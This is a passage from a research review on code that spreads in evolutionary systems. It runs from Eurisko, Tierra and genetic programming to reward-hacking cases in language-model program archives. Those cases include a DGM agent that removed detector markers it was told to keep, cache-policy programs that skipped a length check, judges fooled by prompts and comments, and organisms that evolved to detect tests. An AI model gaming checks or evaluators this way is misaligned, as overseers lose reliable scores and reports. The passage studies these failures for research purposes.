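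The lack of suppression is more puzzling because the driving genes act before meiosis. In Madgwick and Wolf's model, an unlinked suppressor always spreads when drive acts at that stage. The t-haplotype has more parts than the driver in their model, which may matter, but its long survival shows that suppression is not guaranteed even when most genes would benefit from it.

An equally persistent driver occurs in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Its Sex-Ratio chromosome, a form of the X, kills sperm that carry a Y, so male carriers have only daughters. It makes up about 30% of X chromosomes near the US-Mexico border and becomes rarer toward Canada, where it is absent. This pattern has barely changed in the United States since the 1930s, and the driver's inversions are more than a million years old. In laboratory populations, however, the chromosome can spread rapidly and cause extinction.

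Price and colleagues consider several explanations for the missing suppressors, but there is evidence against each. Researchers probably haven't overlooked them, because large studies in four different decades found none. The driver probably does enough harm to select for suppressors, because a shortage of males should strongly favour genes that restore sons. The species can suppress at least some drivers, since a subspecies in Colombia completely suppresses a younger one called *Overdrive*. The right mutations have probably occurred, because the populations are large and have had a very long time.

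They find it more plausible that the driver became hard to suppress through repeated rounds of suppression and escape. Its inversions keep more than 2,100 genes together as they are inherited, and several of these genes could strengthen drive or disable old suppressors. Crosses with the Colombian subspecies offer some support. Edvalson and Larracuente report that when Bladen and colleagues put the Sex-Ratio chromosome into an otherwise Colombian genome, most males became sterile. One explanation is that the Colombian flies lack a suppressor from an earlier round, so the driver kills the sperm that carry the driver as well as those that don't.

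Price and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this explanation. If the old suppressors have disappeared, the genes that disabled them no longer help the driver. Mutations should gradually destroy these genes, especially if the genes reduce fitness, and then a simple suppressor should work again. Biologists have not identified the driving genes, so they cannot yet check whether this has happened.

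A driver without a suppressor can stay rare if its carriers reproduce poorly. Males with the Sex-Ratio chromosome make fewer sperm, a disadvantage that matters most when females mate with several males and the sperm compete. Price and colleagues consider this disadvantage one of several forces that might hold the driver at a stable frequency. Those forces would have to vary from place to place to explain why the driver is common in the south and absent in the north.

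The Stowers Institute, whose researchers study *wtf* genes, reports that this family of drivers has lasted more than 100 million years, ten times longer than any other known driver. During that time, individual genes in the family could lose their poison, become suppressors or give rise to new drivers. Edvalson and Larracuente describe a model in which selection favours such change even without suppressors, because a driver with a new poison can kill spores that are protected only against the old one.

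## Self-promoting code in artificial evolution before language models

Between the early 1980s and 2000, researchers built several systems in which pieces of code, as well as whole programs, competed for copies, credit or computing time. Random or rule-guided edits changed the code, as mutation changes DNA. These systems provide evidence on all four routes to spreading without adding capability (a higher measured score, biased parent selection, resistance to removal and transfer between lineages), though the evidence is much better for some routes than for others.

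### The heuristic that signed other heuristics' discoveries

Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, looked for new concepts in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and war games, and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its own search. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program kept each concept as a record with named slots. Heuristics were records too, so one heuristic could examine, alter or delete another.

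Two of the slots mattered for credit. One held the record's worth, a number from 0 to 1000 that reflected how useful the record had been to the program, for example how little computing time it had wasted. The record for a weapon called the energy gun lost 100 points after Eurisko tried to draw analogies between it and other weapons and found little. The other slot named the record's creator. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the creator slots all named Lenat at first, but as Eurisko worked on a war game, more and more of them named a heuristic.

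*Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981) reproduces the log of a run in which tasks are labelled with the heuristic to credit for them. The log also shows part of a heuristic called H1, which sets the priority of a task it proposes to the average of its own worth and the worth of the concept involved. If H1's worth rose from 500 to 999, the priority of its tasks on a concept worth 500 would rise from 500 to about 750. When several heuristics applied and were otherwise equal, Eurisko also chose those with higher worth. A high worth therefore gave a heuristic more chances to act, and so more chances to earn credit.

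Heuristics could also be deleted for creating useless records. One rule in the log, with the short title "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage", traced useless new records back to the heuristics that created them and deleted a heuristic if its worth had fallen to 175 or less.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat's group examined it with some excitement but could not see what made it so good. When they monitored it, they found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because it did this only for valuable conjectures, it received credit and avoided blame.

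Lenat does not say which edits produced H59, but judging by the 1981 log, such a rule could arise quite easily. In that run, Eurisko made five variants of H1. One edit changed only a setting for printed messages. Another edit, in the code that calculates the worth of new conjectures, replaced the name H1 with a variant's name. The names in this code were ordinary text, so a random edit could change them like any other part of the code.

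Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included any safeguard written there. He settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. Another troublesome heuristic, which called for eliminating all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible, did not require this protection because Eurisko happened to eliminate it among the first.

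Human inspection helped too. During the war-game runs, Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours, removing heuristics he judged invalid and rewarding those he liked. H59 was easy to notice because its worth was almost the maximum. A rule that added its name to one good conjecture in twenty might have lasted much longer. In *EURISKO*, a letter to Lenat after a talk, Sleeman (1983) called credit assignment "clearly critical" and asked how Eurisko did it.

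The program also exploited the rules of the war game, in which players design fleets of spaceships. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleets won the American national tournament in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat was happy with these loopholes because he wanted to win, but the search had no way to distinguish them from loopholes in the credit system, which he did not want.

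H59 took the first route by raising a measured score, in this case its own. DGM scores whole agents, so a tool inside an agent has no separate score to inflate. H59's trick would need a system that keeps ratings or usage counts for individual tools. A language model that could read the rating code could write the trick on purpose, whereas Eurisko found it by chance. The evidence from Eurisko is one researcher's account of one heuristic, and Lenat does not report whether H59 produced variants of itself. His account is good evidence that a component can gain credit this way, but not that such a component takes over a population.

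### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra was a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built to study evolution. It had no score to game, and a program succeeded only by leaving descendants. Programs reproduced by copying themselves, and random errors altered some of the copies. When memory filled up, the operating system removed programs, generally the oldest first, though errors while running moved a program closer to removal.

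Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions in a memory that could hold 60,000. The program found its own beginning and end, subtracted the two addresses to get its length, reserved that much memory for an offspring, and called a routine that copied its instructions one at a time. It found these places by pattern, so to call the copying routine, for instance, it gave a pattern of four zeros and ones, and the system searched nearby memory for the complementary pattern. A program could write only to memory it owned, but it could read or run code anywhere.

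A single altered bit was enough to produce a parasite. It changed the pattern at the start of the copying routine into the pattern that marked the end of the program. A program with this error calculated its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. Ray explains that when the short program called the routine, the search found no match in its own code. If a complete program lay within the search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the short program could reproduce by running that program's routine.

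The parasite harmed its hosts only by competing with them and did not damage their code. It usually won because it had less code to copy. But once hosts became scarce, many parasites had no copying routine within reach. Their calls failed, the errors got them removed sooner, and the hosts recovered. With mutation switched off, the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles.

Programs of 79 instructions then came to dominate some runs. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of these programs, it reproduced a little and then died out, but it persisted between two of the original programs. Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally invaded populations with this resistance. Ray tested 15 of these 51-instruction programs against a resistant host, and only one could persist. In that program, seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one of the original parasite's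 45.

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 80 | Ran its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Ran its own routine; the 45-instruction parasite died out beside it |
| Parasite that overcame resistance | 51 | Ran a resistant neighbour's routine |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Ran its own routine and took over the processors of parasites |
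| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Relied on similar programs next to it |
| Cheater | 27 | Captured control as it passed between social hyper-parasites |

The hyper-parasite had a copying routine like the one that parasites borrowed, but it did not return control to the borrower. The parasite's processor continued into the hyper-parasite's code, which loaded the hyper-parasite's location and length into the processor. From then on, the processor copied the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. As the population became more uniform, shorter programs that depended on similar neighbours took over, and cheaters later invaded those as well.

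Program length depended heavily on how Ray shared out computing time. If every program got the same amount, short ones had the advantage. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the shortest self-copying program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original. In one run that gave long programs extra time, program length passed 23,000 instructions. When Ray used a rule that favored neither short nor long programs, they stayed near 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps and then jumped to between 400 and 800.

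Tierra's hyper-parasites come closest to the second route, biased parent selection, because they diverted another program's means of reproduction to themselves. The ordinary parasite doesn't fit neatly into any of the four routes, because it is a whole program that became common by dropping a part and using another program's instead. Ray also noticed that parasites copied sloppily and moved pieces of code between programs, which was enough to keep evolution going without deliberate mutation. Moving code this way is a form of transfer between lineages, though Ray had not worked out the mechanism.

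DGM discards any child that can no longer edit code, which partly protects it against programs like the 45-instruction parasite. The check works only if the child has to use its own tools. If agents could call tools from a shared library or from one another, a child could lose its own editor and still pass by using another agent's, and it might take less computation to run, as the parasite did. A language model could also create this dependence on purpose, often for good reason, because programmers are taught to reuse code.

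### Inactive code in genetic programming

Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, breeds programs for a given task and selects parents by score. It usually represents a program as a tree. In the tree for *x* × *y* + 3, the plus sign is the root, and its two branches are *x* × *y* and 3. In crossover, the system picks a random branch from each of two parents and swaps them. If the parents are *x* × *y* + 3 and (7 − *z*) × *x*, and the branches picked are 3 and 7 − *z*, the children are *x* × *y* + (7 − *z*) and 3 × *x*. Code therefore moves constantly between lineages, as it would need to for a component to spread while harming its hosts.

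Programs bred like this tend to fill with code that has no effect, such as *y* − *y* added to a result, or a long calculation multiplied by zero. The trees often keep growing after scores have stopped improving. Researchers call this growth "bloat" and call the inactive code "introns", after the stretches of a gene that cells cut out before making a protein.

In 1995 Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf argued that inactive code spreads because it protects the rest of the program from crossover. A cut in active code usually ruins the offspring, while a cut in inactive code does nothing. Suppose that a program's chance of reproducing is proportional to its score *f*, that it undergoes crossover with probability *p*, and that a cut in active code ruins the offspring with probability *d*. Its effective fitness, which allows for ruined offspring, is then

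*f* × (1 − *p* × *d* × active length / total length).

The next table shows the share of offspring that escape damage when *p* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.75.

| Active instructions | Total instructions | Offspring that escape damage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 33% |
| 20 | 40 | 66% |
| 20 | 80 | 83% |
| 20 | 200 | 93% |
| 10 | 20 | 66% |

At these values, padding can outweigh a difference in ability. A program that scores 0.40 and has 60 inactive instructions out of 80 has an effective fitness of 0.33. A program that scores 0.60 without padding has an effective fitness of only 0.20, so the worse program spreads. A better way to get the same protection is to do the same work with less active code, as the last row of the table shows. Nordin and Banzhaf expected selection to favour this compression too.

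Nicholas McPhee and Justin Miller made a more general argument in the same year. Once many programs have similar scores, selection favours those whose offspring behave most like their parents, however they achieve it. One way is to carry inactive code. If a language has a function that takes two branches and ignores the second, a program can put a large branch in the ignored position, and any swap inside that branch leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. This makes the program no better at the task, but it passes on its abilities more accurately than its rivals do.

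Both arguments concern the third route, resistance to removal, although here the inactive code protects the whole program as well as itself. The benefit has the same upper limit as in a clonal archive, but it can still be large if rivals lose two-thirds of their offspring.

A language model reads the code and changes what seems relevant, rather than cutting programs at random points, so a block of useless text offers little protection. The more general argument holds up better, because a model's edits still break many children, so agents that are easy to modify have an advantage.

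### Code that spreads by being added

*The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming* (Altenberg, 1994) examines what happens to individual blocks of code as programs evolve. Crossover copies blocks into new programs, and some blocks are more likely than others to improve the programs they enter. Altenberg called this likelihood a block's "constructional fitness". He distinguished it from the usual measure of a block's success, the average score of the programs that already contain it.

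Suppose crossover inserts a copy of each existing instance of blocks A and B into one new program per generation, and that the new program survives 10% of the time if the block is A and 2% of the time if it is B. Copies of A then increase by 10% per generation and copies of B by 2%. If the two blocks start equally common and nothing else affects them, A is about 44 times as common as B after 50 generations. This can happen even if programs containing A score no higher on average than programs containing B.

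Altenberg saw that if blocks that tend to improve programs become common, random crossover will produce improvements more often, making the population better at evolving. But the kind of block that succeeds can change during a run. Early on, programs have plenty of room for improvement, and a block may spread because it often improves the programs it is added to. Later, most changes do harm, and a block may spread because adding it makes little difference. Altenberg described this as a shift from innovative to conservative code. A block that always adds zero, for example, would do badly early in a run and rather well later.

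This is the fourth route, transfer between lineages, and it comes closest of the cases here to a selfish gene. The block's success, like a transposable element's, depends on what happens when it enters a new host. *Emergent Phenomena in Genetic Programming* (Altenberg, 1994) includes a table of adaptive systems that lists selection in genetic programming as specified by the designer, but the genetics as partly emergent. Designers choose how to score programs, but the supply of blocks available for insertion evolves without their choosing it.

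In an archive that lets agents share code, a language model decides which blocks to copy and where to put them. How widely a block spreads would then depend partly on how useful it looks. Clear documentation or a promising name could help it spread, whether or not it improves the next agent. This extends Altenberg's argument to a kind of copying that his model does not cover.

### Other explanations of code growth

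Researchers disagreed about whether protection contributes to bloat. There are at least three other explanations, none of which requires inactive code to be beneficial.

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli pointed out in 1997 that, for most scores, far more long programs than short ones achieve that score. A program tree with 5 two-branched operations can have 42 different shapes, and one with 10 can have 16,796, even before counting the choice of operations. So once a search stops finding better scores, random changes among equally good programs will mostly lead to longer ones.

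Terence Soule and James Foster proposed that programs grow because removal and insertion have different size limits. A change that removes only inactive code can take out no more than the inactive branch, which may be small, but the replacement can be any size. If crossover replaces an inactive branch of 5 operations with one of 20, the program grows by 15 operations and keeps its score. Repeated swaps like this make programs longer.

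Later, Poli, Langdon and Stephen Dignum explained why programs grow by looking at the sizes of the children that crossover produces. Swapping branches leaves the two children with the same total size as their parents, but two parents of 20 operations each may produce children of 5 and 35. The very small child usually can't do the task, so selection discards it. The programs left to become parents are larger than average, so the average rises each generation.

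Some experiments suggest that protection against damaging crossover doesn't fully explain why programs grow. Langdon found that programs also grow in searches that use only mutation, where there is no crossover to guard against (though mutation can damage active code too). In 2000 Sean Luke blocked one kind of inactive code from spreading through crossover, and the trees grew faster. He argued that growth causes inactive code to accumulate, rather than the reverse. His result is strong evidence that inactive code was not the main cause of growth in his experiments, but such code could still protect programs where damaging crossover is common.

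Useless code in an archive is therefore weak evidence of self-promotion. Agents may grow because there are more possible long programs than short ones, or because the editing model adds code more readily than it deletes it. To show that a block of code protects its host, an experimenter would have to remove it and compare how many of the host's children work with and without it.

### Conserved money in the Hayek machine

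Eric Baum and Igor Durdanovic designed the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, so that pieces of code could not profit without contributing. This was an old problem in classifier systems, in which a population of simple rules cooperates on a task and an evolutionary search makes new rules from the more successful ones. In *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, Liepins explains that the search works well only if the system can estimate each rule's merit accurately. The usual method, the bucket brigade, passes credit back from later rules to earlier ones. But several rules may act at once and share the credit, so a rule can gain simply by being active when a reward arrives.

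In the Hayek machine, small programs bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner and becomes the sole owner of the task. It takes its actions, collects any reward and sells the task to the next bidder. Programs also pay for their computing time. Those that accumulate money can create altered copies of themselves, and the system removes those that run out.

Baum and Durdanovic relied on two principles. Money is conserved, so a program can gain money only from another program or from the outside reward. Property rights mean that only the current owner can alter the task, and no one else can take a share of its sale.

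Suppose solving a puzzle pays 100. Program A buys the task for 30, makes useful moves and sells it to B for 60. B finishes the puzzle and collects 100, so A earns 30 and B earns 40. A useless program C could buy the task from A for 60, do nothing and sell it to B for 60, but C would earn nothing and still pay for computing time. H59's trick would also fail, because adding its name to a sale would not earn it any money. A useless program could profit for a while if the next buyer overpaid, but that buyer would then lose money and eventually disappear.

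The main test was a version of Blocks World, in which a program moves coloured blocks one at a time to copy a target stack. Baum and Durdanovic reported in 2000 that the economy, starting from random code, learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high. The competing methods solved problems with stacks of at most 8 blocks. The economy also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. These results were impressive for the time and show that a population of selfish programs can produce long chains of useful work. But the competing methods differed in many other ways, so the gap between 8 and 200 does not measure how much the two principles contributed.

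The Hayek machine was meant to block the first route for individual rules by making their measured worth depend on what others will pay. A language model could write programs that bid better than those produced by random variation, but the accounting would work the same way whoever wrote the code, as long as the programs could not edit the accounts. Lenat had to add that protection to Eurisko. Even with accurate, protected accounts, programs could still exploit errors in the reward itself. If some sequence of moves made the evaluator pay 100 for an unsolved puzzle, the program that made the last move would collect the money, and the bidding would pass much of it back to the programs that had set up the exploit.

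## Score exploits recorded in language-model archives

Edits written by a language model can also exploit errors in the reward, and researchers have reported several cases from language-model archives. They usually describe what the evaluator failed to check and which change exploited it, but rarely whether descendants inherited the exploit.

### The agent that removed the detector's markers

The most detailed report comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). Zhang and colleagues had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model that powered the agents, sometimes fabricated tool use in very long conversations. In one example, it wrote a command to run a project's tests and a report that all six had passed, without running anything. The researchers wanted to see whether DGM could evolve agents that prevented this.

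Each agent attempted just three SWE-bench tasks, since a model that invents tool use on one task will probably do so on others. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding invented tool use. It could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model, but only if it had invented no tool use on that task. The agent's final score was its average over the three tasks, from 0 to 2.

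The detector relied on markers that the agent's code recorded whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call instead of making one.

The run lasted 150 iterations. An agent labelled node 96 reached the second-highest score, 1.67, which would be the average if two tasks scored 2 points and one scored 1. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use, then tried remedies such as deleting supposed tool results when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues found no exploit in node 96.

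Node 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. The second removed the markers, although the instructions said not to change them. The agent still recorded each tool's name, input and result, but under new labels. With no markers to imitate, the model could keep fabricating tool use without triggering the detector.

The edit could have been an accident. A comment in the new code gives the reason as "Use structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like ordinary tidying. Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the checking functions from the agents. But the model had been told to leave the markers alone, which indicated that they mattered.

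The innocent comment is weak evidence either way. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which a model submitted code containing an exploit but left the exploit out of its written reasoning or presented it as legitimate. The model could recognise such code as an exploit, but it justified the exploit when judging its own code.

Zhang and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent when agents could see the checking functions, but hiding the functions did not prevent every exploit, as node 114 shows.

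Zhang and colleagues do not say whether node 114 had children. If nodes are numbered in the order they were created, at most about 36 agents could have descended from it. Their code repository links to the model's output logs from the experiments, which might show whether any did.

DGM's selection formula gives little reason to expect node 114 to have many descendants. If the system halved the scores to fit the usual range of 0 to 1, node 114 would have a perfect score, and the formula excludes agents with perfect scores. If it used the scores as they were, the curve is so flat above 1 that node 114 would have less than a 1% advantage over an honest agent that scored 1 and had the same number of children. The experiment therefore shows that DGM can produce an exploit, but not that selection spread it.

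### Honest gains in DGM's main runs

In DGM's main runs, Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded answers, even though the model that diagnosed failures saw the benchmark's private tests. Transfer tests support this finding. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent, and memorised SWE-bench answers could not have helped it there. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during evolution, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent. The reverse test gave weaker support, since the best agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent.

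The Polyglot run also shows how a measured score can exceed real ability without any exploit. Its best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during evolution but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the initial agent solved about 14% of both. Scores on 50 tasks are noisy, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores could alone produce a gap this large.

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agents evolved with four methods, including the hyperagents system. On tasks that had not guided evolution, 10 of the 16 succeeded more often than the agents they started from. The researchers also compared records of 22 cases in which an agent's success on a task had changed considerably. They traced the differences to ordinary behaviour, such as preserving files that a later step needed or stopping before the work was finished. They were not looking for exploits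 and chose only cases with large changes, so they could have missed smaller exploits.

The contrast with node 114 may be partly due to who produces the evidence for the score. In the main runs, the benchmark's tests judged the agent's work on other people's code. In the side experiment, the detector relied on markers written by the agent's own code, so an agent could raise its score by editing that code. The clean result also comes from a 2024 model, and newer models may find exploits that it missed.

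### A missing length check in three cache searches

The same exploit arose in three separate runs of CacheCraft, the program search in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. CacheCraft's programs manage a language model's working memory, which stores information about each token (a word or part of a word) in the input. Each program chooses which tokens to keep within a fixed limit, and the evaluator measures how well the model answers questions with what remains.

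The programs sorted the tokens by importance, with the most important last, and kept only the end of the list. In the exploit, an edit deleted the few characters that truncated the list, so the program returned every token and the model kept its full memory. The evaluator did not check the length of the list, and it rewarded the program for letting the model answer almost as well as it would with its full memory.

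Two of four runs that started from the same program ended with this exploit as their best result. In the final test, programs were supposed to discard 88% of the memory. Both programs scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 for a model with no compression, which made Poudel and colleagues suspicious. When they restored the missing characters, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The exploit had hidden that neither run had found anything better than existing methods designed by people, which scored about 70.

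In the third case, the search broke a second rule. For a longer run of 1,500 iterations, the researchers marked the code that chose the tokens as off limits and left only the scoring formula open to editing. But the search software, OpenEvolve, did not enforce the marks when it applied edits, and its standard prompt did not mention them. By iteration 1073, the run had found a valid program that scored 90.7, within about half a point of the policy the researchers later published. At iteration 1264, a program with the deleted characters reached about 96 and became the new best, and the search did not retain the valid program.

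The two best programs, an exploit and the valid program it displaced, came from different lineages. OpenEvolve divides its population into islands, which evolve separately but sometimes exchange programs, and the two programs arose on different islands.

OpenEvolve's archive makes such an exploit hard to remove. Each island sorts programs into cells by length and by how much their code differs, and each cell holds one program. A new program replaces the current one only if it scores higher. A legitimate program that discards most of the memory is unlikely to outscore one that keeps everything, so the exploit could stay in its cell indefinitely. High-scoring programs are also more likely to become parents. In DGM, by contrast, an exploit cannot displace a legitimate agent, because the system never deletes archived agents.

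Poudel and colleagues do not report how many programs in each run shared the exploit. They analysed 953 distinct programs from their archives to see which signals the scoring formulas used, but they extracted only the editable part of each program. This analysis would have missed the exploit in the longer run, which was in code outside that part.

The evaluator had given the highest score in the archive to a program with what appears to be a careless mistake. They fixed the problem by requiring exactly the right number of tokens at every stage of testing and treating any other number as invalid.

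### Judges misled by prompts and comments

Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 system that evolves prompts to probe another model's safety, used a trained model as its evaluator. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, recounts in *AI Finds A Way* that the first version scored each prompt by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target model's answer was unsafe. Repeated changes made the prompts so unlike ordinary text that they caused errors in both the target and the classifier. The classifier began to label safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not draw unsafe answers. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to exploit.

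This is the clearest report of an exploit becoming common in an archive, since there were enough useless prompts to defeat the archive's purpose. The search also made new prompts by altering high-scoring ones, so the new prompts probably inherited some of the features that confused the classifier. But Samvelyan gives no counts or family trees, and the same kind of strange text could have arisen many times independently.

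A related failure occurred in ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles and sorts them into an archive by the skills needed to solve them. One language model writes the puzzles and another labels the skills. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that listed several advanced skills as necessary, even when the code was simple. The second model copied these skills into its labels. Most of the archive's categories filled up, although the puzzles were much less varied than they appeared.

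The comments in ACES are an example of a component that adds nothing to what a program does. They changed which category a puzzle entered, so they could get it into the archive without making it a better puzzle. The researchers solved the problem by showing the labelling model only the code. It is unclear whether the model that wrote the comments copied them from earlier puzzles or made up new ones each time.

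### Exploits in AlphaEvolve and CloudCast

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes such exploits as a frequent problem. AlphaEvolve evolves programs by having a language model rewrite them. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and redefined "length" for it. A length check, like the one that fixed the cache search, would therefore be safe only if the evaluator first converted the output to a standard list.

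AlphaEvolve has a critique agent that checks an experiment for known weaknesses before it starts. The study reports that this check was useful, but that exploits still commonly appeared during the search. It gives no counts, so the exact rate is unclear.

In CloudCast, the data-transfer task in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, the best genuine programs scored about 0.010, while those that tried to use the evaluator's functions typically scored above 0.015. The researchers found the exploits by reading the programs and then excluded every result above 0.015. This cleaned up the results, but too late to stop the exploits from influencing the search. The cutoff would also miss weak exploits and reject a genuine program that scored much higher than the rest.

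### Selection rules written by hyperagents

All these exploits involve a score or a label. The best chance to observe biased parent selection was the side experiment in which Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents.

All five runs produced a rule that added an exploration bonus to each agent's score:

bonus = *w* × √(ln(total children + 1) / (own children + 1))

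Here *w* sets the size of the bonus. The formula comes from a standard method for dividing trials between successful options and rarely tried ones. Other rules drew parents at random but gave high scorers better odds, and some adjusted those odds as the archive grew or progress slowed. Later rules added bonuses for diversity, recency and top performance.

Like the recency bonus, the exploration bonus can favour the agent whose rule is in force. That agent is always the newest in the archive, so it has no children yet. If *w* is 1 and the archive has produced 50 children, a childless agent receives a bonus of 1.98 and one with four children receives 0.89. The difference is larger than the range of a score scaled from 0 to 1. However, every other childless agent receives the same bonus, so the formula gives the newest one no advantage over them.

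A rule in this experiment can also gain by choosing parents that carry it. The chosen parent passes its own version of the rule to its child, and the child's version then chooses the next parent. Suppose there are two rules, and that rule A chooses a carrier of A with probability *a*, while rule B chooses a carrier of B with probability *b*. If children inherit the rules unchanged and the system chooses one parent at a time, A will control a long-run share of choices equal to

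(1 − *b*) / [(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)].

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, rule A controls 83% of choices and passes to the same share of new agents, even if it has no effect on their scores. This is closer to genetic drive than anything possible under DGM's fixed rule. The calculation is only rough, because *a* and *b* would change in a real archive as carriers accumulated.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any rule favoured the agents that carried it. The average test scores show no sign of serious harm. They were 0.428 with a random draw, 0.491 with rules that agents could edit, and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A strongly self-favouring rule would probably have done worse than a random draw, but a mild bias could easily go unnoticed. With the released logs, one could apply each agent's rule to the same archive and check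 whether it chose that agent's relatives more often than other agents' rules did.

### Resistance to removal and transfer

The notes that hyperagents kept on their results might protect a component from deletion, but they can also speed up the removal of a harmful one, at least when the damage shows in the score. In one published example, agents were learning to predict whether a conference would accept a paper. A change to the prompt made them predict acceptance for 94% of papers, and accuracy fell to 52%, compared with 61% for an earlier agent. The hyperagent wrote in its notes that the change had gone too far, and the next edit rewrote the prompt with stricter criteria.

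The notes also included a recommendation to combine one earlier agent's critical reasoning with another's better balance. This could lead to transfer between lineages, but Zhang and colleagues do not trace any code that moved because of it.

A clear case of resistance to removal predates language models. *AI Finds A Way* recounts a 2001 experiment in which Wilke and colleagues tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving faster reproduction. They tested each mutant separately and discarded it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test conditions and stop copying themselves until the test was over. A component of a language-model agent could evade an archive's filter in the same way, but none of the cases here shows this.

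There is also little evidence of exploits moving between lineages. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* studies how exploits pass between interacting coding agents, which is the same process as transfer in an archive if the agents belong to different lineages. Exploits could spread in two ways in OpenEvolve, which moves programs between islands and shows the editing model three to five other programs from the archive along with the parent. Poudel and colleagues do not say whether the cache exploit spread in either way.

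No one has yet documented a component in these archives spreading by biased parent selection, resistance to removal or transfer without adding capability. Few of the researchers looked for this, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that it does not happen.

### Inheritance and repeated reinvention

The reported exploits differ in how much they reveal about descent.

| Case | What the evaluator took on trust | What is known about copies |
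|---|---|---|
| DGM, invented tool use | Markers written by the agent's own code | One agent described; no report of its children |
| Cache searches | The number of tokens returned | Best program in three separate runs; no counts within runs |
| Rainbow Teaming | A classifier's judgement of unfamiliar text | Filled the archive; no family tree |
| ACES | Comments that described the code | Filled most categories; no family tree |
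| AlphaEvolve | The program's own definition of length | One example from a user |
| CloudCast | That programs would not use the scoring functions | Several programs; no family tree |

A family tree distinguishes inheritance from reinvention, because an exploit arose anew wherever a child has it and the parent does not. The tree also gives the rate of each. Suppose agents without an exploit produce 80 children, 4 of which have it, and agents with the exploit produce 20 children, 18 of which have it. The editing model then reinvents the exploit in 5% of the children whose parents lack it, and 90% of the children whose parents have it keep it. Of the 22 children with the exploit, 18 inherited it.

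Even then, inheritance alone does not show that selection favoured the exploit, since the agent carrying it may have been selected for other reasons. A test for selection would compare how often the system chose agents with the exploit and how often it chose equally capable agents without it at the same stage of the run.

When there is no tree, identical code is an unreliable sign of common descent. In the cache searches, the same few characters disappeared in separate runs that shared no archive after the start, and the starting program did not contain the mistake. Language models often write similar code in similar situations, so matching code is weaker evidence of common descent than a long matching DNA sequence.

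A record of parents can also mislead if the editing model is shown other programs. In OpenEvolve, the model might copy an exploit that the parent lacked from another program in the prompt. This transfer would look like a new origin in the family tree. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to keep each prompt as well as the identity of each parent.

### What anecdotes reveal about frequency

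None of these reports gives a reliable rate of exploitation. Calculating one requires the number of programs researchers examined and the number in which they found an exploit, and most reports give neither. *AI Finds A Way* collects 26 stories chosen because the results were surprising, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes a search system that inspects every candidate that passes evaluation, which makes it possible to count exploits.

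The cache searches come closest to providing a rate. The exploit became the best program in two of four comparable runs, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 7% to 93%. The four runs totaled 2,000 iterations, so the exploit arose at least once per thousand iterations on average. The true figure may be higher, since Poudel and colleagues noticed only the copies that became the best program.

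An exploit this rare per edit can still affect many runs. If each iteration has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it, a run of 500 iterations has a 39% chance of producing it at least once, and a run of 1,500 has a 78% chance. A single occurrence can be enough to affect the run, because the archive keeps high scorers and uses them as parents.

Reported exploits are also likely to be unusually strong. The cache programs came suspiciously close to the score of a model with its full memory, the CloudCast programs scored well above any genuine program, and node 114 had a perfect score. An exploit that added two or three points would look like ordinary progress and could remain in an archive for many generations before anyone read the code.

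## Experiments that vary the selection rule, the filter or the components

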